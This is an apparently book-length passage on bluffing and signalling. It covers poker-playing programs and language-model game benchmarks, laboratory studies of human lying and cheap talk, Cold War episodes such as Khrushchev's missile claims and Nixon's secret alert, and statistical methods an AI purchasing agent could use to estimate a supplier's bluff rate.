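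*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007), by Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling, presented the restricted Nash response, a way to exploit an opponent while limiting one's own risk. The method takes a model of the opponent and a number p between 0 and 1 that sets how far to trust the model. It then solves a game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and can otherwise play freely. At p = 0 the solution is ordinary equilibrium play, and at p = 1 it is the best reply to the model, with no protection if the model is wrong. For values in between, no strategy that risks as little in the worst case would win more against the model than the solution does.

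In the single-bet example this guarantee helps little, because every extra chip won from the constant bluffer means one chip fewer won from a bettor who never bluffs. For example, calling 75% of the time wins 37.5 from the first and 12.5 from the second. Full poker has a vast number of decisions, and some departures from equilibrium win a lot for a small risk. In two-player Texas hold'em, Johanson and colleagues found that their strategies were much harder to exploit than best replies and still profited from the targeted weakness.

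Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm set a stricter standard in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015). Their program's expected winnings over a whole match must never fall below what equilibrium play guarantees, whatever the opponent does. The program keeps a running total of how much the opponent's mistakes have given away. In each round, it chooses the strategy that earns the most against a model of the opponent without risking more than that total. The total counts expected winnings rather than actual chips, because chips can also be won by luck.

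Bluffing too often adds nothing to that account in the single-bet example, because a caller who calls half the time wins 25 per deal however often the bettor bluffs. A strictly safe program would therefore keep calling half the time unless the bettor also made expected-value mistakes. If the bettor checked every strong hand, for example, the safe caller would win 50 per deal, and the extra 25 would cover the risk of calling every time for one deal. A player has to accept some risk to exploit someone whose only fault is bluffing too much.

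The first programs to beat professionals mostly avoided this problem by approximating equilibrium instead of modelling their opponents. Libratus beat four specialists at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017, and Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019. Their core method, counterfactual regret minimisation, has a program play against itself and shift towards the actions that would have done better. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of its strategies approaches equilibrium. Pluribus won without that guarantee, which doesn't extend to six players. Libratus did track the bet sizes its opponents favoured, but its developers used this data overnight to repair gaps in the program's own strategy. As Murgoci and colleagues point out, such systems play each hand as if against a new opponent.

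### AlphaExploitem, a program that learns to exploit

Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, at Delft University of Technology, tried to train a program to both play safely and exploit its opponents. Their program, AlphaExploitem, extends AlphaHoldem, a 2022 system that learned strong poker by playing against its own earlier versions but kept no memory between hands. AlphaExploitem takes in its cards, the betting so far in the current hand, and a record of every completed hand against the current opponent, including any cards the opponent showed.

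In AlphaExploitem, a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, condenses each past hand into a list of numbers. A second transformer combines these lists into one summary of the opponent. Another network merges the summary with the cards and the current betting, then outputs a probability for each possible action. AlphaExploitem learns which of an opponent's habits matter, whereas earlier programs often relied on statistics their designers chose, such as how often an opponent raises.

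Murgoci and colleagues trained it against three groups of opponents:

- a league of its strongest past versions, which pushes it towards sound play;
- scripted weak players, seven for Kuhn poker and eight for Leduc hold'em, including maniacs, nits and "calling stations" that rarely fold;
- a wider store of its own earlier versions, which have less predictable flaws and can themselves react to past hands.

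They then tested it on the scripted players from training and on new ones. They also ran the same program with the record of past hands hidden, which isolates the benefit of knowing the opponent. The last column shows the most that any strategy could win from each opponent, averaged across opponents.

| Game and opponents | With past hands | Past hands hidden | Equilibrium strategy | Maximum possible |
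|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, from training | 1.10 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, new | 1.16 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 1.92 |
| Kuhn, from training | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, new | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

In Leduc hold'em, about half of the program's winnings, measured in chips per hand, depended on remembering the opponent. The program gained the most against very aggressive players and heavy bluffers, and could win little from cautious players.

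AlphaExploitem's ability to read its opponents carried over to opponents it hadn't trained against, but with some loss of accuracy. Murgoci and colleagues conclude that it exploits both groups equally well. Its winnings in Leduc poker were similar against both, but the new opponents were easier to beat. It took about 72% of the possible winnings from the opponents it had trained against and 60% from the new ones. In Kuhn poker, the shares were about 94% and 50%.

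Every test opponent followed a fixed table of probabilities, except one Kuhn player that switched between maniac and constant folder every 50 hands. None of them could notice that AlphaExploitem was exploiting them and adapt, as a person might. No people took part, both games are much smaller than real poker, and the program's memory covers a limited number of hands.

AlphaExploitem also nearly broke even against an equilibrium player, which Murgoci and colleagues take as a sign of robust play. This is weak evidence that it is hard to exploit. In the single-bet example, a caller who always calls does as well against a balanced bettor as one who calls half the time, but can be exploited by a bettor who stops bluffing. Training a new opponent specifically to beat AlphaExploitem would be a harder test.

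### How language models play

Language models have learned from a great deal of written poker advice, but they remember earlier hands only if someone gives them a record. Recent tests provide more evidence of fixed playing styles than of adaptation, although most could not clearly distinguish the two.

In March 2026, Provost and colleagues at GTO Wizard, a company that sells poker training, tested a range of language models at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Each model played 5,000 hands against the company's own program, which plays close to equilibrium. They measured results in big blinds, the standard unit of betting, per 100 hands. A strong professional wins about 5 against human opponents. The best model, GPT-5.3, lost 16. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20, and the much older GPT-4 lost 136. A simple program lost 65 by folding whenever it could.

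The models were also predictable. When the opponent opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 raised again only with its best hands and called with almost everything else. A watchful opponent could read each re-raise as a sign of great strength and fold. An equilibrium player also re-raises with some weaker hands, so its re-raises reveal less about its cards. Provost and colleagues think the models choose the best action for the cards they hold without considering how they play across all the hands they might hold.

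GTO Wizard's program doesn't adjust to its opponents, so it never exploited this habit. The models' losses came from expected-value mistakes, and someone who studied their play could probably win more than the program did. Some of the mistakes were basic. GPT-5.3 misread its own cards in about 2% of hands, for example by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit. The test also couldn't show whether the models adapt to their opponents, because they saw each hand in isolation.

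Better instructions reduce these losses. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a program that classifies each situation, looks up advice from expert players and narrows the model's options to reasonable ones. Against the same GTO Wizard opponent, GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands with ordinary instructions and 5.7 with this help. Claude Opus 4.7's losses fell from 17.0 to 8.7. The advice covers cards, position and betting patterns, and the opponent plays close to equilibrium, so the gain reflects sounder general play.

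#### Tests that gave models a chance to adapt

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) made learning about an opponent much easier. Ten language models played one another at two-player Texas hold'em in runs of 100 hands, and could see the full text of the run so far. After every hand, both models saw each other's private cards, even if one had folded, so bluffs did not stay hidden. The organisers instructed the models to play equilibrium strategy by default and to depart from it only to exploit the opponent. Each pair played 20,000 hands, and the organisers used every sequence of cards twice, with the seats swapped, to reduce the effect of luck.

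The models had very different styles. The last two columns of this selection show how they responded when the opponent opened with a raise.

| Model | Big blinds won per 100 hands | Folded | Raised again |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | 8% | 35% |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | 13% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | 23% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 | 44% | 6% |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | 21% | 18% |

GPT-5 mini raised with 98% of its hands when it acted first. It would have done better by folding every hand, which loses at most 75 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-5.2 raised almost as often when it acted first and won the most, so aggression alone doesn't explain the ranking.

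Grok 4 won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents, so much of its profit came from large wins over weak players. A model would produce this pattern if it had learned to attack weak players, or if it played aggressively against everyone. The overall totals can't distinguish these explanations, but comparing the first hands of each run with the last would help.

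In *Poker Arena*, Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) tried to measure bluffing and adaptation directly. Seven language models played 50 tournaments of 20 hands each at one table. They received running statistics on their opponents and kept private notes between hands. A bet or raise counted as a bluff attempt if it came after the first shared cards were dealt and the model had less than a 35% chance of winning. Another language model read the player's private reasoning and judged whether the player knew its hand was weak. Without this step, a model that had misread its cards could get credit for a bluff.

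In the bluffing score, the share of bluffs that made everyone fold counted for 40%, the share that were intentional for 25%, and the share made on suitable shared cards for 20%. The remaining 15% compared how often a model called with a weak hand with how often it bluffed. Grok 4 scored highest, at 0.83 out of 1, but it bluffed only six times, four of them successfully, and Singla and colleagues require 20 attempts for full confidence. The judge was GPT-5.4 mini, which is closely related to one of the players, although the study's stated rule was to avoid this.

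The score is also a poor guide to whether a model bluffs at the right rate, because no part of it compares how often the model bluffs with the equilibrium rate, and the last component rises as the model bluffs less.

A separate score for reading opponents combined how differently a model played against different opponents with how specific its private comments about them were. Grok 4 again scored highest, at 0.46 out of 1. The seven models scored almost the same on a measure of profitable change over time, and 1,000 hands may be too few to separate them. Singla and colleagues also tested whether three of the models played better with notes from an earlier tournament. With the notes, GPT-5.4 won about 115 more chips per session, while Kimi K2 won 109 fewer and Claude Opus 4.6 won 43 fewer. Each comparison used ten pairs of short sessions, and all three differences could be due to chance.

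### Liar's Poker and the assumption of honesty

The clearest evidence that models fail to adapt comes from Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. Each player holds a few secret digits and bids on how often some digit appears across all hands, for example "four 2s". The next player must bid higher or challenge. If everyone challenges, the bidder can stand by the bid or, once only, raise it. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained a program called Solly on small versions of the game by having it play against itself.

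Solly beat GPT-4.1 in 60% of 1,000 two-player hands and OpenAI's o3 in 55% of another 1,000. Both models worked out which bid the probabilities favoured and made it, and mostly assumed that Solly's bids were honest. GPT-4.1 never used its right to replace a bid, although replacing a bid is a natural chance to bluff. The models learned the result after each hand and could look back over up to 100 hands, but Dewey and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found no sign that they tracked Solly's habits, adapted to them or bluffed now to gain later.

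In a smaller trial, two copies of o3 played against Solly at the same table. Each copy treated the other's bids as honest, and both bid so predictably that their bids revealed a lot about their cards. One copy won 15 units per 100 hands, the other lost 12 and Solly lost 3. Dewey and colleagues expect that people who can adapt would easily beat such models in games with several players, but they didn't test this.

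A later revision of the study added newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. All still lost to Solly when playing unaided. Most did better when shown the probabilities Solly would assign to each move in their position, and some then beat Solly.

Solly also played people with decades of experience, some of whom had played for high stakes at the investment bank Salomon Brothers. It won 48% of 100 hands in the smallest two-player game, 55% in a larger one and 54% in a three-player game against two people, so it was roughly their equal. In the three-player game, it replaced its bid in about 33% of hands, often as a bluff, while each person did so in about 8%. Experienced players had thought it wise to do this far less often than Solly did.

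Like the language models, Solly doesn't adjust to its opponent during play. Dewey and colleagues trained another program just to beat Solly in the smallest game, and it won 56% of 1,000 hands. The people who played Solly at the same game had only 20 hands each to find a weakness.

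## How people bluff, over-signal and misread each other

Equilibrium models assume that senders care only about what they win and that receivers work out exactly how far to trust them. Real people differ on both counts. In some laboratory games, senders pass up lies that would win them more, and in at least one they bluffed more often than the equilibrium rate. As receivers, people tend to take strangers at their word, but governments often mistake a rival's confused actions for a hostile plan.

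### Lying less than would pay

In the simplest test of honesty, which has no opponent, a participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and is paid in proportion to it. The experimenter can't tell whether any one person lied, but knows what a group of honest people would report on average. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 such studies, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. On a scale where the top report pays $1 and an honest group would average 50 cents, actual groups averaged about 62 cents, so they gave up roughly three quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

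Some of those who lied did not claim the highest number. In the six-outcome versions, people in almost every group reported the second-highest number more than one time in six, perhaps because a five looks less suspicious than a six.

Abeler and colleagues then ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out what limits lying. In one, participants drew from an urn. When the proportion of high-paying draws rose from 10% to 60%, the share of people with a low draw who claimed a high one rose by almost 30 percentage points. People also exaggerated less when a computer recorded the true draw, even under a procedure designed to reassure them that a lie would have no consequences. Abeler and colleagues think the best explanation is that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest.

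The urn experiment in effect measured a bluff rate, which rose when real strength was common. If threats work the same way, a sales manager is more likely to bluff in a year when many suppliers face a real squeeze, because her claim looks ordinary. A purchasing agent that still used last year's bluff rate would miss the change.

The lies in *Deception* (Gneezy, 2005) had an obvious victim, unlike a false report of a die roll. Student senders knew which of two options would pay another student more, and sent that student a message claiming to identify it. Receivers followed 78% of the messages. When a lie would gain the sender $1 and cost the other student $1, 36% of senders lied. When the same gain would cost the other student $10, only 17% lied, and when the gain and the loss were both $10, 52% did. In a comparison group, students could impose the selfish option without saying anything false,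 and they did so more often in all three cases. Concern for the other student therefore explains only part of the restraint, and some people were also reluctant to lie.

Even a true message can be an attempt to deceive. In *Deception through Telling the Truth?!*, Matthias Sutter (2009) asked senders in a similar game what they expected the receiver to do. Around 30% told the truth hoping the receiver would disbelieve it and choose wrongly.

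### Exaggerating and informing at once

Other experiments tested Crawford and Sobel's theory of cheap talk directly. In *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, Cai and Wang (2006) found that senders overcommunicated, meaning that their messages revealed more of the truth than the most informative equilibrium allows. Receivers also relied on those messages more than they should have.

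*Pinocchio's Pupil* (Wang, Spezio and Camerer, 2009) repeated the test with 60 students at the California Institute of Technology. In each round, the sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and sent a number to the receiver, who then chose a number. The receiver earned most by matching the secret number. The sender earned most if the receiver's choice was above the secret number by a set gap of 0, 1 or 2, which the receiver knew. The main version lasted 45 rounds, with changing partners. The table gives the correlation between the secret number and the receiver's choice, where 1 means the choice followed the secret number perfectly and 0 means it didn't follow it at all.

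| Gap between what the two sides want | Predicted correlation | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.32 |

By this measure, the students overcommunicated only at the largest gap, where receivers should have learned nothing from the messages and chosen 3 every time. The receivers did learn something, but they averaged 80.6 points a round, no better than the 80.8 predicted for receivers who ignored every message. This is probably because they followed the messages too closely and lost about as many points to exaggerations as they gained from the truthful part.

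*Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* describes the evidence of the past 25 years as showing that senders tend to simply add an amount to the true number. Exaggeration and overcommunication can occur together because a receiver who knows the amount can subtract it.

The difficulty is that senders add different amounts. Wang and colleagues looked for the rule that best fitted each of 17 senders. The middle column shows what a sender following each rule would say when the secret number is 2 and they want the receiver to choose 3.

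| Sender's rule | Message | Senders |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 2 | 1 |
| Name the number the receiver should choose | 3 | 4 |
| Add more, to allow for a receiver who discounts | 4 | 3 |
| Best response to how receivers really behaved | 4 | 4 |
| Equilibrium | 5 | 4 |
| No clear rule | – | 1 |

A message of 4 could mean 4 from one student and 2 from another, so its meaning depends a lot on the sender. Seventeen people are too few to show how common each rule is in general.

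Wang and colleagues also tracked where some of the senders looked on the screen. Senders spent about five times as long on the payoffs for the true number as on those for any other number. The receiver didn't know the true number, so a sender imagining the receiver's position would have had to consider all five numbers. The senders' pupils also widened more when they told bigger lies, which could reflect effort or guilt. Guilt probably isn't the whole explanation, because senders who paid more attention to the receiver's payoffs lied more.

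With a gap of 1, receivers missed the secret number 59% of the time. A statistical model that combined the messages with the senders' eye movements missed it 29% of the time. But the senders didn't know anyone would use their eye movements this way, and they could have learned to look elsewhere.

### Bluffing more than would pay

People can err in the other direction at cards. *Blind Stealing* (Van Essen and Wooders, 2013) used a deck of one ace and three kings. The first player put 1 chip into the pot, the second put in 2, and each received one card. The first player could then fold or bet 3 more chips. If the first player bet, the second could fold or call by adding 2. An ace won the pot, and two kings split it. In equilibrium, a first player with a king bluffs half the time, and a second player with a king calls three quarters of the time.

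The participants were 42 students without poker experience and 34 who had played for more than four years on average. Each played up to 200 hands against a single opponent from the same group, and their final chip count determined their chance of winning $50.

| | Bluffed with a king | Called with a king |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 69.0% | 78.5% |
| Poker players | 65.6% | 74.3% |
| Equilibrium | 50% | 75% |

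The students bluffed too often, but against opponents who called as often as they did, a bluff lost only about 0.05 chips on average, so a player could keep making this mistake for a long time without noticing. Opponents could have punished it by calling with a king, which was worth about 0.3 chips more than folding at the students' bluff rate, yet the students folded kings more than a fifth of the time. They improved with practice, and their bluff rate fell from 72.5% in the first 100 hands to 65.3% in the second.

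An earlier experiment found the opposite. In *Randomization and Adaptive Learning in a Simplified Poker Game* (1997), Rapoport, Erev and colleagues had 30 pairs of people play three small poker games. The players who knew the cards bluffed less often than in equilibrium, and their opponents called too often.

The contrast between honest die-rollers and heavy bluffers comes partly from using different benchmarks. In the die experiments, a person who cared only about money would lie at every opportunity, while in the ace-and-kings game the equilibrium bluff rate is 50%. Someone who lied about a bad roll or a weak hand 60% of the time would therefore be more honest than the first benchmark predicts but more deceptive than the second.

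Falsely reporting a die roll can also trouble a person's conscience and damage their reputation, whereas bluffing in poker does neither, because a bet states nothing false and players accept bluffing as part of the game. This difference may also help explain why the two poker experiments disagree. Van Essen and Wooders described their game in the language of real poker, whereas Rapoport and colleagues presented theirs largely in abstract terms. The games also had different rules, so comparing them can't settle whether the wording mattered.

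The same sales manager may therefore bluff freely about stopping deliveries, which she sees as haggling, but be reluctant to give a false figure for her costs, which she sees as lying. The purchasing agent should judge the credibility of her threats separately from that of her factual claims.

Individual players also varied widely around these averages. In the first 100 hands, 28 of the 42 students bluffed significantly more than half the time and two significantly less. Three students bluffed with every king they held in that position during the match. The experienced players varied less, but half of them also bluffed significantly too often. Sixteen of these players supplied records of their online games, and those who bet aggressively online also did so in the laboratory. A person's style can evidently carry over between similar settings.

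### How receivers go wrong

Receivers in these games trusted too much, and people listening to strangers do the same. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined experiments in which more than 24,000 people judged whether someone was lying. They were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They accepted 61% of true statements but caught only 47% of lies. The psychologist Timothy Levine calls this tendency a truth default, meaning that people assume honesty until something makes them suspicious. The habit is sensible in ordinary life, where most statements are true, but it makes people easier to deceive in a dispute where the other side gains by bluffing.

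Senders, in turn, overestimate how easily others can read them. Thomas Gilovich, Kenneth Savitsky and Victoria Medvec (1998), in *The Illusion of Transparency*, had students tell lies in front of one another. The liars guessed that about half of their listeners had spotted the lie, when only about a quarter had. The same illusion could mislead an honest sender. A manager who means her threat may think her tone has proved it and see no need to back it up by holding back a delivery. If the agent then stands firm, she may take this as a deliberate challenge.

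Governments are often more suspicious than individuals. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis used historical cases and psychology to argue that leaders see other states as more unified and more calculating than they are. They look for a plan behind events that accidents, routines or internal quarrels produced. They credit their own policy when a rival does what they want, but blame its hostile intentions when it does something they dislike, overlooking the possibility that it is reacting to them. Two states that arm out of fear can then each take the other's weapons as proof of aggression. Jervis also recognized that a government can make the opposite mistake and see a real aggressor as merely frightened.

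An accident during the Cuban missile crisis shows the danger of assuming that an opponent's actions are planned. On 27 October 1962, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace because of a navigation error. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that the Soviet side could easily have taken it for a nuclear bomber. Nobody in Washington had meant to send a signal, but the flight could have changed Moscow's beliefs as much as a deliberate flight would have.

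Costly signals ought to reduce such errors, but experiments suggest that they help some receivers more than others. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018), Keren Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon gave crisis scenarios to members of the Israeli parliament. Sunk costs and tied hands both made a state look more resolved to politicians and the public. But the politicians differed considerably in how credible they found the signals, and their general outlook on foreign policy explained these differences better than their military or political experience did.

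*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun, 2020) reports two survey experiments that tested how Americans responded to reassuring signals about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Costly concessions had the most effect on people who needed the least reassurance, so the same evidence pushed opinions further apart. To predict a signal's effect, a sender has to know what the receiver already believes as well as how costly the signal is.

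### Khrushchev's missiles

Nikita Khrushchev over-signalled Soviet nuclear strength in the late 1950s. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October a rocket of the same family launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Khrushchev then claimed that Soviet factories were mass-producing missiles. In November 1959 he told journalists that a single factory had produced 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year. Two years later, the Soviet Union still had only a handful of intercontinental missiles in service. His son Sergei, a missile engineer, recalled asking him how he could say that the country produced rockets like sausages when it had only two or three. Khrushchev answered that the important thing was to make the Americans believe it.

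Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush's *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (1966) traces how Khrushchev used claims about Soviet missile strength to support his pressure on the West over Berlin. The claims worked for a time because they were partly true. Sputnik proved that the Soviet Union could build a powerful rocket, but it didn't show how many the country could build.

American intelligence agencies estimated in February 1960 that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by the middle of 1961. Air Force analysts argued for higher figures, and Army and Navy analysts for lower ones. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped bring the estimate down to between 10 and 25 launchers. A month later Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, announced that the United States was ahead.

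By then Kennedy had campaigned on a supposed "missile gap", and the United States was expanding its own missile force. Khrushchev's bluff had helped cause this buildup, which he then faced from a weaker position. Sputnik had also alarmed Americans, and the armed services had budgets to defend.

### Nixon's secret alert

In October 1969, President Nixon sent Soviet leaders a signal that they may never have understood. He wanted them to press North Vietnam into a settlement, and hoped they would fear what he might do if they refused. *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, by Scott Sagan and Jeremi Suri (2003), uses declassified documents to describe what followed. From 13 October, American forces around the world raised their readiness. Near the end of the month, B-52 bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew patrols over northern Alaska.

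Nixon wanted Soviet intelligence to notice these moves without the American public finding out. The secrecy weakened the signal, because it spared Nixon any audience costs if he backed down. It also left the moves unexplained. Even the commanders who carried out the orders didn't know what the orders were for, so a Soviet analyst who intercepted their messages would have found no mention of Vietnam.

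The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, met Nixon on 20 October, during the alert, and offered no concession on Vietnam. The alert ended at the end of the month with no visible change in Soviet or North Vietnamese policy. Soviet forces probably detected at least some of the activity, but it is uncertain how their leaders interpreted it. They may have taken it for an exercise, recognised the threat but not believed it, or connected it with China, whose troops had fought Soviet troops on the border that year. Because Nixon knew what the bombers were supposed to mean, he could easily have overestimated how clear their meaning was in Moscow.

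### How far the findings carry

Most of the laboratory evidence comes from students playing for small sums, but the aversion to lying seems to extend well beyond them. About half of the participants in the studies that Abeler and colleagues combined were not students, including children, bankers and nuns. Behaviour differed only modestly between countries. The possible gain from lying ranged from a few cents to $50, and people lied about as much for larger sums as for smaller ones. Those who reported repeatedly claimed slightly less, so practice did not appear to increase lying. These findings don't show how people behave when the stakes are much higher, such as when a lie could save a business or win a war.

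There is less evidence for overcommunication across cultures. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found it among Taiwanese participants playing the same five-number game as the Californian students. The same participants came closer to equilibrium in a simpler version with three numbers. Some of the apparent honesty in the five-number game may therefore come from the difficulty of working out the best lie. If so, experienced negotiators would show less of it.

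A person's role may also affect how honest they are. In *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry* (2014), Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel Maréchal asked employees of a large bank to report coin tosses for money. Those who had first answered questions about their jobs reported winning 58% of their tosses, compared with 52% for those asked about everyday life. Zoe Rahwan and colleagues later repeated the test with bankers in other regions and found no significant effect, so thinking about their jobs doesn't reliably make bankers less honest.

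Unlike nearly all of these participants, the sales manager speaks for an employer, will meet the same customer again next year and may lose her job over the outcome. The purchasing agent can use the laboratory averages as a rough first guess about her, but her own record of threats and deliveries should soon count for more.

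## How an AI system can learn one person's signalling habits

The purchasing agent can start from how often suppliers bluff on average. To judge this sales manager's next threat, it also has to make a prediction from her past conduct. It can do this in four main ways, each of which needs different information.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring goals from choices | One person's choices, and what each option would be worth under each possible goal | The probability of each goal |
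| Updating a rate | A population average and a count of one person's bluffs | That person's estimated bluff rate |
| Imitation | Many recorded situations and what people did in them | The probability of each move in a new situation |
| Asking a language model | A written account of the person, the situation and the history | A prediction in words or numbers |

### Inferring goals from imperfect choices

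If the manager always chose what paid her most, one choice would rule out every goal under which that choice was a mistake. Real people make mistakes, so researchers usually assume that they are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often but not always. The usual formula, called softmax, goes back to work by the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959:

P(a) = exp(β × U(a)) / sum of exp(β × U) over all the options

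U(a) is what option a is worth to the person, and β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0, the person is equally likely to choose any option. When β is large, the person almost always picks the best one. The formula gives the probability of a choice given the person's goal, and Bayes' rule uses it to calculate the probability of a goal given the person's choice.

Holding back a week's deliveries left a resolved manager $10,000 better off if the agent yielded, and an unresolved one $10,000 worse off. In the table, U is in units of $10,000, and the starting probability that the manager is resolved is 40%.

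| β | Resolved manager holds back | Unresolved manager holds back | Chance of resolve if she holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 38% | 52% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 64% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 93% |

The agent should yield if the chance that the manager is resolved is above 60%. It should therefore yield to this signal if her β is 1 but stand firm if it is 0.5, because a signal from an erratic sender is weak evidence of resolve, even if it would be nearly conclusive from a calculating one.

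The agent has to work out both her goal and her β from the same few choices. *Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind* (Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues, 2019) points out that this problem has no unique answer unless one also knows how the person plans. A manager who threatens every spring may badly want a higher price, or she may be repeating the threat out of habit.

Some researchers model a particular source of error instead of general noise. *More Than Irrational* (2025) treats irrational choices as the result of imperfect memory and infers the flaws in a person's memory from their behaviour. The method assumes that the program already knows how the person's decision problem works, but a purchasing agent knows much less than that about the decisions made in a supplier's sales office.

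### Updating a personal bluff rate

It is simpler to ignore the manager's goals and count her bluffs. The agent can treat the population average as if it were a number of earlier cases and add her own cases to it. Suppose suppliers bluff at an average rate of 40%, and the agent gives this average the weight of ten cases, four with a bluff and six without. If the manager has bluffed in k of the n disputes in which she was unresolved, then:

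estimated bluff rate = (4 + k) / (10 + n)

Statisticians call this a beta-binomial update, because the starting estimate is a beta distribution, here Beta(4, 6), and the count of bluffs follows a binomial distribution.

If she bluffed in four of five such disputes, her estimated rate is 8/15, or 53%. This is well below the 80% in her own record because five cases could easily be unrepresentative. The new estimate still changes the agent's decision. At a bluff rate of 40%, about 63% of threats are real and the agent should yield, but at 53% only about 56% are real and it should stand firm.

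Giving the average the weight of ten cases depends on a judgement about how much people differ. If managers were nearly all alike, it might be right to give the average the weight of 100 cases, and her four bluffs in five would raise the estimate only to 42%. In the card experiments, individuals bluffed at very different rates, which is a reason to give the average a small weight. A small weight makes the estimate less certain because it depends more on her short record. After five cases, her true bluff rate could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 77%.

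### Imitating people and asking language models

Imitation needs far more data. In behavioural cloning, a neural network trains on records of what people did and learns to predict their next move. No single supplier's record is long enough to train such a network from scratch, so the network mostly learns what a typical person would do. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) reports that networks trained this way have often played chess, Go and the board game Diplomacy worse than the people they copied.

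A language model needs no special training, since the retailer can give it the manager's emails and ask what she will do. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorBench*, tested 20 models on this kind of prediction. In one task, a model saw the instructions for an economic game and a person's choices in earlier rounds, then predicted that person's next choice. On a scale from 0 to 100, the best model, Claude Opus 5, was wrong by 17.7 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol was wrong by 22.0 points, more than the much older GPT-4.1 at 18.1. When the models saw only the person's choices in other games, the smallest average error was 24.8 points.

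A longer personal record did help predict answers to a personality questionnaire. The best model got 32% of answers right from a person's demographic details, and 49% when given that person's answers to all the other questions.

Huang and colleagues also trained two models further on about 650,000 pieces of behavioural data. The models became 46% to 63% better at reproducing the spread of behaviour in a population, but only 4% to 12% better at predicting individuals. More data about people in general may therefore do little to help an agent read one manager.

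### Bluffs that nobody calls

All these methods learn from a record that the agent's own decisions help shape. If the agent yields to a threat, it never finds out whether the manager would have carried out the threat.

Suppose the two sides have 20 disputes. The manager is resolved in eight and threatens in all of them. She is unresolved in the other 12 and bluffs in six, so her bluff rate is 50%. The agent stands firm against half of her 14 threats and finds that four were real and three were bluffs. It also knows that she was unresolved in the six disputes without a threat, because she always threatens when resolved. Its record therefore has three bluffs in nine unresolved cases, a rate of 33%, whereas an agent that always yielded would have recorded no bluffs.

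The agent can correct for this by counting each exposed bluff twice, since it tested only half of the threats. That gives six bluffs in 12 cases, which is the correct number. The correction works only if the agent chose at random which threats to test. If it stood firm whenever a threat sounded like a bluff, it would have exposed most of the bluffs already, and counting them twice would overstate how often she bluffs. Random testing also costs money, because the agent will sometimes defy a threat that it should have yielded to.

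Standing firm doesn't always reveal whether the manager was bluffing either. If the biscuits arrive on Friday after all, she may have meant what she said and been overruled by her boss.

### How many cases it takes

Even an unbiased record has to be long to separate two similar bluff rates. Suppose the agent wants to know whether the manager bluffs a third of the time or half of the time. By the usual standards, a test should raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time and detect a real difference 80% of the time. The number of cases needed is approximately:

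n = [(z₁ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is 1/3 and p₁ is 1/2. The value of z₁ is 1.96 if the test is for a difference in either direction, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detection. The top of the fraction is 1.96 × 0.471 + 0.84 × 0.5, or about 1.345. Dividing by 1/6 and squaring gives about 65 cases. If the agent tests only whether the rate is higher than a third, z₁ falls to 1.645 and the number of cases falls to about 52.

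These must all be cases in which the manager was unresolved and the agent found out whether she had bluffed. She is unresolved in 60% of disputes, so 65 cases would take about 108 disputes even if the agent called every threat. No leader will expose even five bluffs in a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, which lasted 13 days.

The agent has to act long before it has statistical proof. The difference between these two rates matters because the agent should yield to a manager who bluffs a third of the time and stand firm against one who bluffs half the time. If it relied on the raw share of bluffs in ten revealed cases, it would misjudge the first kind of manager 21% of the time and the second kind 38%.

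These mistakes are fairly cheap, though. Wrongly standing firm against the first manager costs about $3,300 per threat on average, and wrongly yielding to the second costs about $1,400. Confusing bluff rates that are far apart would cost more, but a short record can identify an extreme bluffer even though it can't measure a moderate bluffer's rate. A manager who bluffs 10% of the time has only a one in a thousand chance of bluffing on three threats in a row, so three straight bluffs are good evidence that a manager's rate is higher than that.

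### People who change

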